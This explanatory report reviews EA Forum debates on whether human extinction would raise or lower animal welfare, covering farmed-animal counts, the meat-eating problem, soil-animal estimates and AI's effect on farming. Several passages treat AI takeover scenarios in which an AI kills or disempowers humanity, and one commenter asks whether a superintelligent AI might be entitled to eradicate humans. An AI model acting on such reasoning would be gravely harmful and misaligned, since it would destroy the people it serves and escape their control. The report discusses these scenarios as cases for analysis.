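# Would human extinction be good or bad for animals? The EA Forum debate and what it means for ranking AI risk

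## What the question is and how the EA Forum came to ask it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out how a given amount of money or labour can do the most good, which involves comparing very different causes. They argue about those comparisons on the EA Forum, a public website. The causes they support include animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction, which can conflict. Humans farm and catch other animals in enormous numbers and take over the land that wild animals live on, so whether humanity survives matters a great deal for animals.

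The question is whether the total welfare of all non-human animals from now on would be higher if humans died out than if they survived. If it would be higher, the sign of human extinction for animals is positive; if it would be lower, the sign is negative. A positive sign would not make extinction good overall, since the comparison leaves out everything humans would lose. The dispute is about the value of outcomes and how to rank donations, and no position in it is a proposal to harm people.

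### Three outcomes that often run together

One kind of catastrophe kills humans, but other animals survive. A pandemic or a nuclear war could do this, and the Forum post *Human extinction’s impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* adds the case of an AI that kills humans but fails to keep itself running. Farming would stop, and predators would kill most of the domestic animals, though dogs and horses might come to resemble their wild ancestors. Wild animals would live on, possibly for hundreds of millions of years.

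An AI takeover could also destroy most wildlife by diverting land, energy or materials to other uses. Farmed and wild animals would then disappear together. The same post notes that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes scenarios that end all animal sentience. Its author asked acquaintances in AI safety what share of predicted AI catastrophes would have this result but did not get an estimate.

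Humans might instead survive but lose control of the future to AI. This is one form of disempowerment, a term that covers loss of control whether or not humans die out. Farms might then continue or close, and wildlife might spread or shrink, depending on what the AI does with the planet. AI x-risk, the risk that advanced AI kills all humans or permanently takes control from them, includes all of these cases.

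Merging them causes trouble. Write $W_h$ for total animal welfare if humans stay in charge and $W_0$ for the total after the catastrophe. The catastrophe is good for animals if $W_0 - W_h$ is positive and bad if it is negative. If the catastrophe also kills the animals, $W_0$ is roughly zero, and the sign depends on whether animals living alongside humans would have had good or bad lives in total. If the animals survive, the sign depends on whether humans make things better or worse for them. Suppose someone thinks wild animals mostly suffer and that humans reduce their numbers, so that $W_h = -90$ and a world with animals but no humans scores $-100$. For that person, a pandemic that kills only humans is bad for animals (by 10), and an AI takeover that ends all animal life is good for them (by 90).

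### How many animals there are

Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* uses United Nations figures to count the farmed land animals killed each year. Green Queen, a food news site, reports that factory farms hold 23 billion land animals at any one time, 74% of the total, which implies a total of about 31 billion. Fishcount, a project that estimates how many fish people kill, provides estimates for farmed fish, and Vegan Sustainability repeats Fishcount's older figures for farmed crustaceans. Compassion in World Farming (2024), a farm-animal charity, summarises a study of wild catches that one of its staff co-wrote.

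Estimates of wild animal numbers are much rougher. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) gives the writer Brian Tomasik's ratios of wild animals to humans. The table multiplies those ratios by eight billion people.

| Animals | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 83 billion | killed for meat in 2022 | Our World in Data |
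| Farmed land animals | about 31 billion | alive at one time | derived from Green Queen |
| Farmed fish | 130 billion (range 86–180 billion) | killed in 2022 | Fishcount |
| Farmed shrimps | 210–530 billion | killed in 2017 | Vegan Sustainability |
| Farmed crayfish, crabs and lobsters | 43–75 billion | killed in 2017 | Vegan Sustainability |
| Wild-caught fish | 1.1–2.2 trillion | caught per year, 2000–2019 | Compassion in World Farming |
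| Wild vertebrates | roughly 10^14 | alive at one time | derived from Brauner and Grosse-Holz |
| Insects and spiders | roughly 10^18 to 10^20 | alive at one time | derived from Brauner and Grosse-Holz |

*Human extinction’s impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* treats 10^18 sentient animals as a high estimate, so the bottom row could be a hundred times too large. Even then, insects and spiders would outnumber farmed land animals by tens of millions to one. Neither estimate includes mites and nematodes, which may be far more numerous and whose numbers change when people farm land.

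### Adding welfare up

Most people in this debate add welfare across individuals, so they count pain in two animals as twice as bad as the same pain in one. On this view, an extra animal with a good life raises the total, and one with a net negative life, which contains more suffering than happiness, lowers it.

Adding up the welfare of chickens and humans requires an exchange rate between them. Many Forum writers use an animal's welfare range, which is the gap between the best and the worst it can feel per unit of time, as a fraction of the human gap. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to EA, puts the chicken's at 0.332 (titotal, 2024, *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings*). The organisation compares how animals respond to good and bad experiences, and allows for a roughly one-in-five chance that chickens feel nothing. Its method assumes that only pleasure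 and pain matter and that equal amounts count equally, whoever has them. Weighting by neuron count instead would make one human count as much as about 340 chickens rather than three, since a chicken has about 250 million neurons and a human about 86 billion.

Nobody knows which future will happen, so the comparison has to use expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities:

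$$EV = \sum_s p_s \sum_k N_{sk}\, r_k\, q_{sk}$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability of future $s$, $N_{sk}$ is the total number of years that animals of kind $k$ live in it, $r_k$ is their welfare range, and $q_{sk}$ is how far their average welfare is above or below neutral, as a share of that range. People can disagree about every term, but changing $q$ for wild animals flips the answer most easily because their $N$ is so large.

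### The exchange over the long-term future

Brauner and Grosse-Holz asked whether reducing the risk of human extinction makes the whole future better in expectation, counting all sentient beings rather than animals in particular.

They first argued that nearly all the beings who might ever live would live in futures where humanity, or something humanity built, settles space, so those futures dominate the sum. Projecting today's world outward didn't settle whether that sum is positive. They judged human lives good on average, farmed animals' lives probably bad, and wild animals' lives unclear but potentially bad. Their model gave a positive total when they weighted beings by neuron count, but a negative one when they used the square root of neuron count, which narrows the gap between large and small animals (a human then outweighs a chicken by about 18 to 1).

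So the sign has to come from elsewhere, and they infer it from what future agents will want. Those agents' preferences could resemble the ones people today would hold after long reflection, be unrelated to them, or be their exact opposite. There are vastly more ways to want something irrelevant than to want the opposite, so opposed preferences seem unlikely. Agents who share some of our values will deliberately create a lot of what we value, while indifferent agents will deliberately create little that is good or bad. The good futures should therefore contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue. The argument's obvious weakness, which they acknowledge, is that agents can also cause harm as a side effect, as people did when they built factory farms without wishing to hurt animals.

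They add that if humans die out, another species, extraterrestrials or a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend) might settle space instead, and would probably do it worse. Work against extinction also tends to prevent smaller catastrophes and promote cooperation. They conclude that such work is positive in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences, though the heading where they call this conclusion robust covers only non-AI causes of extinction. For misaligned AI, they rely on the argument about who might settle space instead, and think that reducing this risk is probably good even on the most sceptical moral view they consider.

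The paper's argument supports less about animals than its title suggests, because its section on farmed and wild animals reached no clear conclusion. A short appendix on a humanity that never leaves Earth is closer to this report's question. In it, they judge that effects on wild animals very plausibly matter more than farming, because wild animals are so numerous and factory farming may end. Humans have so far mostly reduced wild populations by destroying habitat, which is good if those animals' lives are net negative and bad if they are net positive. They still expect most views to favour human survival, partly because humans might learn to improve life in the wild.

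DiGiovanni replied in 2021 with a critique, much of it about how the sum treats suffering. If enough mild happiness can outweigh any amount of agony, then a world with a vast number of people in pure torment, plus a still larger number whose lives are barely worth living, is better than a world where everyone is blissful. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. DiGiovanni sees this as a reason to consider views on which no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently intense suffering. On those views, a future that is good on average can still be worse than an empty one, because in expectation it contains astronomical numbers of miserable lives.

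The empirical half of the critique bears on animals more directly. DiGiovanni grants that, for someone focused on reducing suffering, one of the best reasons to want humans to survive is that they might reduce the suffering of wild animals. But conservationists would probably resist, and humans might spread wildlife instead. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that our descendants put wildlife, or simulations of it, on a million Earth-sized planets. In expectation, that adds a whole Earth's worth of wild animals, which would cancel out the benefit of ending all wild animal suffering here.

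DiGiovanni treats the rival settlers similarly. Let $p$ be the probability that someone else settles space after human extinction, and $x$ how many times as bad that would be as human settlement. A person who already thinks human settlement is bad should favour human survival on these grounds only if $px > 1$. At $p = 0.2$, settlement by others would have to be more than five times as bad, and DiGiovanni doubts that the evidence supports this. DiGiovanni recommends working on the quality of future lives instead, and explicitly argues against trying to raise extinction risk.

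The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, and if a reader assumes one in a billion instead, the effect is negligible. The disagreement about value is harder to resolve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves accept that settling space looks bad on strongly suffering-focused views, at least if the universe contains nothing else that matters, so a good deal of the dispute is about how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering.

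### The October 2024 vote

By 2024 there were signs in the Forum's surveys and donation votes that discussion there was moving people towards animal welfare. Tremlett (2024) cited these signs in *Announcing Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week (Oct 7-13)* and set up a debate week, in which users vote on a statement with a slider and write posts about it. The statement was that animal welfare would be a better use of an extra $100m than global health. Tremlett chose $100m to make people think about ambitious projects. For comparison, one estimate put US donations to farmed-animal advocacy at $91m a year. Each vote showed the user's name, and voters could add a comment.

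In the results accompanying the EA Forum's *Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week* (2024) page, 564 votes had a mean of 0.70, where 0 is full disagreement and 1 is full agreement. Voters clearly leaned towards animals, but this is weaker evidence about the views of EA as a whole.

Animal advocates may have been overrepresented in the vote. In *weeatquince's Quick takes*, weeatquince (2024) suggested that people in animal welfare had more reason to post because animal charities are short of money and depend heavily on EA donors. In the replies, MichaelStJules added that animal advocates overlap more with EA and take part in more of its online discussion. CB accepted that there was probably some bias but still thought most people on the Forum preferred animal welfare, since global health is the established cause and could have drawn plenty of votes. The 146 voters who commented averaged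 0.72, barely above everyone else, so the most engaged participants don't seem to have raised the mean by much, though this comparison leaves out people who didn't vote. In the discussion of *The EA community still donates far more to global health causes*, one commenter guessed that less engaged people lean towards global health, and also pointed out that large donors dominate the donation totals, which makes those totals a poor measure of the community's views too.

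The question asked about "extra" money, meaning money on top of current spending, so a voter could agree and still want global health to keep the larger budget. The slider also had no units, so the mean of 0.70 doesn't measure the share of voters who agreed or how much better animal welfare is. In a comment on the announcement, Barry Grimes objected that "global health" covers only some of the ways to help humans, although Tremlett had defined it as anything aimed mainly at human wellbeing.

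Many voters also had cost-effectiveness figures in mind. Published estimates based on nearly the same sources made campaigns to free hens from cages 1,500, 60 or 35 times as cost-effective as top global health charities. titotal rebuilt the calculation and posted it on 14 October, the day after the week ended. The calculation starts from an estimate that past campaigns moved 42 hens out of cages per dollar, and cuts this by 40% because future campaigns will probably find it harder. Each hen avoids pain worth about 0.24 DALYs (a DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is one year of healthy human life lost). That makes about 6,000 chicken DALYs per $1,000. Multiplying by the welfare range of 0.332 gives roughly 2,000 human-equivalent DALYs, against about 20 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets.

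The ratio was about 100, but it fell to about 1 when neuron counts replaced welfare ranges. The 1,500 figure, from the Forum writer Vasco Grilo, seems to come from putting much more weight on severe pain and not discounting for harder campaigns. titotal traced the 60 figure to what looked like an error about how long hens lay eggs, and Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities replied that the choice behind that figure was in some sense the conservative one. The direction of the result stays the same under most of these corrections, but it depends heavily on the welfare ranges.

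The vote did not rank extinction or AI x-risk, but anyone who agreed with the statement because they accept those welfare ranges should, to be consistent, also use them when valuing humanity's survival, not only when allocating the $100m. If the average farmed land animal has the same welfare range as a chicken, the 31 billion alive today have a combined capacity for welfare equal to that of about 10 billion humans, which is more than the actual human population. (Weighting by neuron count instead gives a figure closer to 90 million.) Human extinction would remove nearly all of those animals and change the lives of far more wild ones.

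JackM raised a small version of the problem in the comments under Tremlett's announcement, noting that saving human lives changes how many animals people kill for food and that we don't know whether it makes future populations larger or smaller. Grilo has estimated the harm from meat-eating. EA Forum users took up extinction itself in the Existential Choices week of 17–23 March 2025. A year later, in the *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, they debated whether artificial general intelligence that goes well for humans will also go well for animals.

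## Farmed animals: the case that human survival adds suffering

Farmed chickens, pigs and shrimps exist because people pay farmers to breed them. So if most of them have net negative lives, every extra year of human survival adds suffering, and it adds more as the population grows and people can afford more meat. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) cites a 2018 version of this argument by the philosopher Todd May, who thought that humans torment so many animals, and are so unlikely to stop, that people should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable.

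### The meat-eating problem in numbers

On the EA Forum, this argument usually appears on a smaller scale, as an objection to charities that save human lives. The objection, called the meat-eating problem, is that saving people or making them richer increases the number of farmed animals, whose suffering may outweigh the human benefit. Grilo (2024), in *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, estimated the size of this problem for an average person in 2022. GiveWell evaluates global health charities, and the grants in the title affected people in China, India and Nigeria.

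Grilo multiplied the number of farmed animals per person by the harm, in DALYs, of one animal's year on a farm. He did this for poultry, for shrimps, and for fish together with other aquatic animals. He then divided the total by the value of the person's own year, 0.883 DALYs, which is one year minus the average loss to illness and disability:

$$\frac{3.53 \times 0.754 + 14.0 \times 0.165 + 32.9 \times 0.265}{0.883} \approx \frac{13.7}{0.883} \approx 15.5$$

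On these numbers, the average person causes about 15 times as much suffering to farmed animals as that person's own life contains happiness.

| DALYs per person in 2022 | World | China | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to poultry | 2.66 | 3.26 | 0.467 | 0.841 |
| Harm to farmed fish and similar animals | 2.30 | 7.64 | 1.03 | 0.178 |
| Harm to farmed shrimps | 8.73 | 19.9 | 3.05 | 1.08 |
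| Total harm | 13.7 | 30.8 | 4.55 | 2.10 |
| Value of the person's own year | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.879 | 0.908 |
| Ratio of harm to value | 15.5 | 34.6 | 5.17 | 2.31 |
| Ratio if shrimps feel nothing | 5.61 | 12.3 | 1.70 | 1.12 |

Shrimps make up almost two-thirds of the world total, and their welfare range is extremely uncertain. Rethink Priorities' 5th and 95th percentile estimates are 0 and 1.15, and the higher one would mean that a shrimp can feel more than a human. Switching from the lower estimate to the higher one, with all other inputs unchanged, raises the world ratio from 5.61 to 372. Even if shrimps feel nothing, all four ratios stay above 1, though Nigeria's is only just above it.

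The shrimp count may also be too high. Grilo divides the yearly supply by the weight of one shrimp, which gives the number produced in a year, and then multiplies that number by the harm of a full year of life. If farmed shrimps live for only half a year, for example, the shrimp term halves and the world ratio falls to about 10.6.

The 0.754 for poultry is the chicken's welfare range (0.332) times 2.27. The 2.27 is Grilo's estimate for broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat: one year in conventional conditions is as bad as 2.27 years of a practically ideal chicken life are good. He based it on data about how long the birds spend in pain. For fish he reuses the broiler's 2.27 with a welfare range of 0.0725, the average for carp and salmon, so the fish term depends on chicken data. For shrimps he uses a welfare range of 0.031 and a year 8.55 times as bad as an ideal one is good.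 (The post's text gives 7.13, but his weights for different slaughter methods produce 8.55, which matches his table.)

The world ratio would still be 1 even if all the harms were about a fifteenth as large as Grilo estimates, which for a broiler means a year only 0.15 times as bad as an ideal one is good. But if broilers have lives even slightly worth living, the poultry term changes sign. Mogensen cites Norwood and Lusk, who reviewed the conditions in 2011 and concluded that broiler farms don't cause large-scale suffering, since the birds have ample food, water and litter and only about 5% die before slaughter. The welfare ranges matter just as much. With the neuron-count weights that titotal tried, the harm to poultry would fall from 2.66 DALYs to about 0.02.

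Grilo did not conclude that saving lives is bad overall. His estimate covers only farmed animals in the near term, and he thinks that chickens in some countries could have good lives within a few decades. He also accepts that the effect on wild animals could make saving lives good, and his later estimates include soil animals. Parents tend to have fewer children when fewer children die, so saving lives might reduce the later population. He asked GiveWell to explain why it leaves out farmed animals. He also asked it to favour work that improves lives without lengthening them, such as mental health care, or to offset the harm by funding animal charities.

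### Objections and replies

Karthik, who works at GiveWell but was giving a personal view, replied under Grilo's post that animals deserve much less weight, and rejected any weighting that implies saving children does net harm. Karthik did not offer a rigorous philosophical defence, and later explained that the commitment came from life experience, including being Indian. One commenter called this motivated reasoning, because it starts from the conclusion and adjusts the premises to fit. Another thought that reasoning back from firm moral judgements protects people against clever but wrong arguments.

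Karthik's position may be easier to hold consistently than it looks. Dividing Grilo's weight for every animal by 35 would bring even China's ratio just below 1. It would also reduce titotal's estimate of how far cage-free campaigns beat bednets from about 100 times to about 3 times. A person could therefore accept the lower weights, keep saving lives and still prefer to fund cage-free campaigns.

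A more empirical objection is that the people GiveWell helps eat far less farmed meat than average. Nick Laing, who works in northern Uganda, redid Grilo's figures for Nigeria, which received 88% of the grant money Grilo counted. Poor rural families mostly keep chickens or buy them locally, so Laing cut the poultry harm to 37.5% of Grilo's figure, the fish harm to 50% and the shrimp harm to 10%. The total harm came to 0.51 DALYs, less than the roughly 0.9 for the person's own year. Laing acknowledged that these cuts were guesses based on experience on the other side of the continent.

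Grilo answered that Nigeria imports 2.5 million tonnes of fish each year, and that if all of it is farmed, the ratio rises back to 1.41. He also argued that very poor people have less happiness to set against the harm. Assuming that welfare is proportional to the logarithm of daily spending in dollars, he estimated that someone at the extreme poverty line has 29% of the average Nigerian's welfare, which raises Laing's ratio to 1.95. This adjustment is weak, because the formula implies that a life on one dollar a day is worth nothing, and the 29% depends heavily on the spending level at which welfare is set to zero.

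In the same thread, a commenter named David pointed out that India exports up to 95% of its shrimps and doubted that poor villagers eat any. Grilo replied that his supply figures already account for trade and that India's ratio is 1.70 even without shrimps. It drops to about 0.53 if the other farmed aquatic animals, which David also thought these villagers rarely eat, are excluded too. So the case that saving lives does harm looks weak for the people these grants reach, but much stronger for the average person worldwide.

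Higher prices could weaken the case further. More buyers push up the price of meat, so other people eat a little less. Karthik mentioned this effect but didn't rely on it. Grilo calculated that the effect would have to cancel about 94% of the added suffering to bring the world ratio down to 1, which he thought unreasonable. For Nigeria it would need to cancel only 57%, and less if Laing is even partly right about diets.

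Many commenters objected to the whole exercise. JWS called the problem repugnant and thought people should doubt any rule that leads to it. Another critic said it amounted to condemning a child for meals the child hasn't eaten and may choose not to eat. Others replied that Grilo was comparing donations, that ordinary morality lets people decline to give to global health for many reasons, and that one needn't be a utilitarian to face the problem. It arises for anyone who gives to global health, thinks animal suffering can sometimes outweigh large human benefits, and wants to avoid donations that do net harm. Jason found it hard to see why the reasoning would apply only to charity. This worry has some force, since nothing in the arithmetic is specific to donations.

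The calculation may also matter little for deciding where to donate. Ben Millwood argued that whatever harm global health charities do to animals is much smaller than the harm of not funding animal charities. Grilo broadly agreed, and called the meat-eating problem mostly a distraction from finding the best use of money. He estimated that donating $2.98 to cage-free campaigns would offset the harm an average person causes to farmed animals in a year.

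### From one life to the whole species

Some of these objections don't apply to extinction. Extinction would affect everyone, not just the poorest people, so the relevant ratio is the one for the whole world. Price effects would also disappear because nobody would be left to buy meat. With eight billion people, Grilo's figures imply about 110 billion DALYs of farmed-animal suffering a year, compared with about 7 billion DALYs of human life.

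But those figures describe a single year, and extinction would remove all future years. If farming continues as it was in 2022 for $T$ more years and then ends, human survival still adds suffering for farmed animals, because the end of farming doesn't undo what came before. Only good farmed lives later on could turn their total positive. The picture changes once human welfare counts as well. If humanity lasts $H$ more years at its present size, its own welfare outweighs the harm when

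$$H > 15.5\,T$$

If animal farming continued for another fifty years, it would take about 775 years of human life to outweigh the suffering it caused. That is short compared with the futures people usually have in mind when they call extinction a catastrophe. If farming lasts as long as humanity does, the good in human lives never outweighs the animals' suffering.

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Mogensen similarly argued that the animal case for extinction assumes present trends will continue or get worse. He compared farming with slavery, which nearly every society once accepted and then prohibited fairly suddenly. He also observed that people find it hard to give up a practice once they depend on it, and that decades of criticism from philosophers such as Peter Singer haven't ended factory farming.

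Farmed animals' lives might instead become good. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* (2026) suggests that farmers treat animals badly because treating them well costs money, and that this cost will become trivial if AI makes everyone very rich. But it also acknowledges that people already refuse many improvements that would cost them almost nothing, so greater wealth would help only if people also wanted to treat animals better.

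### Whether AI would replace farming

The other hope is cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in steel tanks. Many people in EA expect advanced AI to make it cheap and good enough to replace farming, but it is doubtful that today's AI is moving things that way. In *AI and Cultivated Meat*, a report for Rethink Priorities, Moulange and McAuliffe (2026) found that AI can help with much of the science, such as designing the liquid that feeds the cells, but that a shortage of shared data holds this back. They found that AI is unlikely to help overturn political bans, and they couldn't tell whether it would make consumers more willing to eat the product. Conventional meat producers can use the same tools and have more data and money, so the net effect on farming is ambiguous. The report covers only about the next five years and assumes no artificial general intelligence (AGI)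 in that time.

*Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* (2026) takes up what happens if AGI does arrive. For cultivated meat to displace farming, someone has to direct AI at the problem, and then the science, factories, regulators, politicians and consumers all have to fall into place. Seven US states have already made it illegal. Supplying even 0.3% of the world's projected meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the tank capacity that the pharmaceutical industry now has. The author illustrates how the hurdles compound with made-up probabilities:

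$$0.95 \times 0.85 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.70 \approx 0.11$$

The factors stand for science, manufacturing, regulation, politics and consumers. The 11% isn't a forecast. One commenter objected that the factors aren't one-off events, since governments can pass bans and later repeal them. That matters a lot for extinction, because the relevant period is centuries rather than the next decade or two. The post also warns that if AGI makes people rich before cultivated meat is widely available, they may buy more conventional meat and entrench farming further.

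*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* forecasts futures in which humans as we know them still exist. It gives an 80% chance that AI makes cultivated meat possible and, if so, a 40% chance that cultivated meat or another method without living animals supplies most meat, for 32% overall. The 40% is low because the same robots and cheap materials would also cut the cost of raising animals. Very rich people would then choose by taste, and many prefer food that seems natural. A more hopeful post, *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026), gives a better than 20% chance that transformative AI produces a technical roadmap for clean meat within 15 years. According to the post, this would make ending factory farming much easier but would not end it automatically.

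People who work on AI safety tend to find all this too conservative. A commenter on the AGI post argued that superintelligence would probably follow AGI quickly and make today's regulators and voters irrelevant. The author conceded that most of the post's conclusions would not hold in that case, but thought that institutions and tastes could be slow to change. Another commenter, responding to the 32% forecast, wrote that most people in AI safety expect biological humans to largely disappear after transformative AI even if things go well, and meat-eating would presumably disappear with them. If so, the forecast covers only a small part of the futures that AI safety work makes more likely.

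### Why a negative animal total need not settle the matter

Suppose farmed animals' total welfare is negative and larger in size than the human total. Leaving wild animals aside, human survival is then bad overall if we should simply add everyone's welfare together, but Mogensen describes alternatives. Simple addition implies that enough slightly bad lives outweigh any number of wonderful ones. To avoid this, one can score each life with two numbers, $(a, b)$, where $a$ covers higher goods such as autonomy and scientific understanding and $b$ covers ordinary pleasures and pains. One can then compare totals on $a$ first and use $b$ only to break ties. If a very good human life scores $(1, 0)$ and a broiler's scores $(0, -1)$, then $n$ such humans and $m$ broilers total $(n, -m)$. That is better than an empty world's $(0, 0)$ however large $m$ is.

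Mogensen thinks it is not unreasonable to place the best human lives and the average American broiler's life in this relation, provided that the broiler's life falls only slightly short of being worth living. On Grilo's figure of 2.27, the broiler's life is much worse than that. If severe pain also lowers $a$, the human lives no longer take priority automatically. The view also has a serious drawback, since any gain in the higher goods, however small, would justify any amount of milder suffering.

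He also examines the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding a bad life makes the world worse while adding a good one is neutral. It seems to favour extinction, because future miseries would count and future happiness wouldn't. But if the world contains one person with welfare 5, adding two people at −1 and 5 is plausibly better than adding the same two at 1 and 1, because one gains more than the other loses. Adding them at 1 and 1 is neutral, so adding them at −1 and 5 can't make the world worse. Adding a bad life and a good one together therefore needn't be bad overall, even though the bad life is bad on its own and the good one is only neutral.

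This defence is weaker than it seems once farmed animals are included. The step from 1 and 1 to −1 and 5 works because the gain exceeds the loss, but on Grilo's numbers the combined total for humans and farmed animals is negative, so the same step fails here. Mogensen also warns that the neutrality of good lives can cancel other benefits of human survival, so the asymmetry can't show that survival is better.

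In the interview, Mogensen still expected extinction to be very bad, though he thought these arguments should make people somewhat less sure of it. He added that an AI civilisation that replaced humanity would not need to eat, so intensive farming would end then too, but he didn't know whether wild animals would be better or worse off.

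## Wild animals: why the answer can change sign

Farms take up land that wild animals would otherwise live on. Michael St Jules, commenting on Grilo's *Debate* (2025), wrote that animal farming uses about 36% of the world's habitable land and crops for people use another 7%. If humans died out, most of that land would return to forest or grassland, and the number of small wild animals would probably rise. If those animals have net negative lives, farming prevents a lot of suffering, and human extinction could be bad for animals overall even though it would end animal farming.

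### Grilo's estimates for soil animals

Grilo quantified this in mid-2025 in *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails*. The soil animals in his estimates are nematodes (tiny worms), springtails (small relatives of insects), mites, ants and termites. He estimated that there are about 5 × 10^20 of them, roughly 98% of them nematodes.

| Type of land | Soil animals per square metre |
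|---|---|
| Temperate forest | 8.9 million |
| Temperate grassland | 6.3 million |
| Tropical forest | 5.3 million |
| Tropical grassland | 3.0 million |
| Crops | 1.3 million |
| Pasture | 0.7 million |
| Desert | 0.05 million |

The average person in a low-income country uses about 8,700 square metres of farmland. If saving a life adds that much cropland in place of tropical grassland, each square metre would have about 1.7 million fewer soil animals, or 15 billion fewer in total. Grilo put a nematode's welfare range at 0.0000067 of a human's, and guessed that its average year is 67% as bad as an ideal nematode year is good. With similar figures for mites and springtails, each extra year of human life would prevent soil-animal suffering equivalent to about 71,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of healthy human life. The person's own year adds less than one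 QALY. For GiveWell's top charities, Grilo's published ratio of the soil-animal benefit to the human benefit was 87,600 to 1.

These numbers reverse the meat-eating problem, because the land that feeds farmed animals now counts in favour of saving lives. They also imply that campaigns to get people to eat fewer animal products do harm. Grilo accepted both conclusions. When a commenter asked whether a superintelligent AI might be entitled to eradicate humanity, he replied that killing all humans would harm soil animals because it would reduce farmland.

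He was much less sure about the direction of the effect than about its size, and put the probability that it is good for nematodes at only 58.7%. That figure takes for granted that farming reduces their numbers, so it is really the probability that their lives are net negative. The −67% came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Grilo had asked for a best guess. He then assumed a normal distribution around it, with the 5th and 95th percentiles 500 percentage points on either side. This gives a standard deviation of 3.04, so

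$$P(\text{net negative}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.67}{3.04}\right) \approx 0.587$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Halving the assumed spread would raise the probability to 67% without anyone having learned anything about nematodes.

### How neuron counts drive the size of the effect

Rethink Priorities never published a welfare range for nematodes, so Grilo extrapolated from its figures for larger animals. He fitted two curves relating welfare range to neuron count. Their estimates for a nematode differed by a factor of about 270, and he used a weighted average of the two.

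In August 2025 he replaced the two curves with a single rule and added ants and termites. The new post, *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way* (Grilo 2025), sets an animal's welfare range at

$$r = \left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{human}}}\right)^{e}$$

where $N$ is its number of neurons. If the exponent $e$ is 0, every animal has the same welfare range as a human. If it is 1, welfare range is proportional to neuron count. A typical soil nematode has about 240 neurons and a human about 86 billion, so raising $e$ by just 0.1 cuts the nematode's welfare range by a factor of seven.

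| Exponent | Nematode's welfare range (human = 1) | Effect of GiveWell's top charities on soil animals, as a multiple of the benefit to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.9 billion |
| 0.19 | 0.02 | 263 million |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 610,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^−9 | 41.5 |
| 2 | 8 × 10^−18 | 0.00001 |

The two effects are about the same size at an exponent of 1.2. An exponent of 0.19 explains 79% of the variation in the latest estimates from Rethink Priorities' work. But the animals used for that fit included no nematodes, and a report for the same project found no good evidence that neuron counts predict the capacities that matter for welfare. Grilo preferred 0.5 in August and has since moved to 1, which cuts his central estimate by a factor of about 15,000. He now thinks the effects on soil animals could be anything from negligible to the only effects that matter.

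### Objections to counting nematodes

In *Debate*, Grilo asked organisations that use Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges to count soil animals or explain why they don't. Bob Fischer, who led the project that produced the ranges, replied that his team had built its models for animals with good evidence of sentience, and that people shouldn't apply them to animals below some threshold of plausibility. He added that one can use the ranges without simply maximising expected value. Many people refuse to let a tiny chance of an enormous benefit decide what they do. Philosophers call the problem of such tiny chances Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over their wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

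Laura Duffy, also of Rethink Priorities, thought the 6.8% probability of nematode sentience that Grilo had cited from the project was too high. Duffy had made an off-the-cuff judgement that "probably not sentient" meant 10–35%, which pushed the figure up. The other people whose views went into it had given less than 1% or less than 2%. Duffy declined to name a new number but thought the probability was much closer to zero, and low enough to count as a Pascal's mugging.

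Grilo asked what separates nematodes from silkworms, which the project had included with a sentience probability of 8.2%. Duffy answered that Fischer had chosen adult insects as the edge cases and had added juveniles only to see what the model implied. Grilo also pointed to research suggesting that 6.8% is too low for nematodes, which learn, remember and, when hungry enough, cross a noxious area to reach food. On the mugging, he argued that soil animals would still dominate for someone who gave only 10% weight to the view that one should maximise expected total welfare. Duffy rejected that way of combining moral theories because it lets a theory one mostly disbelieves determine every decision.

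Even if the probability of nematode sentience were 0.1% and the nematode's welfare range shrank in proportion, the mid-2025 estimate for nematodes alone would still be about 1,200 times the benefit to people. Fischer worked through an example with a 0.5% chance of sentience to show that the method doesn't guarantee high scores. It gave a welfare range of 0.00027, which he didn't endorse for nematodes but which is about 40 times Grilo's figure. Soil animals would drop out of the sum for someone who refused to multiply very small numbers by very large ones and act on the result.

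Wladimir Alonso of the Welfare Footprint Institute, which measures how long animals spend in pain, gave another reason to leave out ants and nematodes. He doubts that they can suffer intensely, and sees no sound basis for weighing long periods of mild pain against short periods of agony. By Grilo's August figures, one year of a broiler's life is as bad as about 8,800 years of nematode life. Someone who cares mainly about severe pain would not accept that ratio, and would probably decide the question by looking at farmed animals and larger wild animals.

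### What Grilo changed his mind about

The nematode estimates were a weaker part of the calculations, and none of these objections addressed them. Grilo had counts of mites and springtails for each type of land, but not of nematodes. So he multiplied the arthropod counts by about 50, the worldwide ratio of nematodes to other soil animals. The claim that cropland has fewer nematodes than forest therefore rested on the assumption that nematodes follow the same pattern as the arthropods.

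On 3 November 2025, in a comment under the August post, Grilo reported that direct counts don't clearly show that farming reduces soil animals. In data from Li and colleagues (2022), cropland and pasture might have more or fewer nematodes than natural land, and another review also left the comparison with forests unresolved. He was now unsure whether farming reduces soil animals, and he stopped recommending global health charities and anything else that doesn't reduce uncertainty about soil animals or microorganisms.

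Let $a$ be the probability that farming reduces nematode numbers and $b$ the probability that their lives are net negative. If the two are independent, the probability that farming helps nematodes is

$$p = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

With $b = 0.587$ and $a = 0.5$, $p$ is exactly one half. Raising $a$ to 0.6 only brings it to 0.52.

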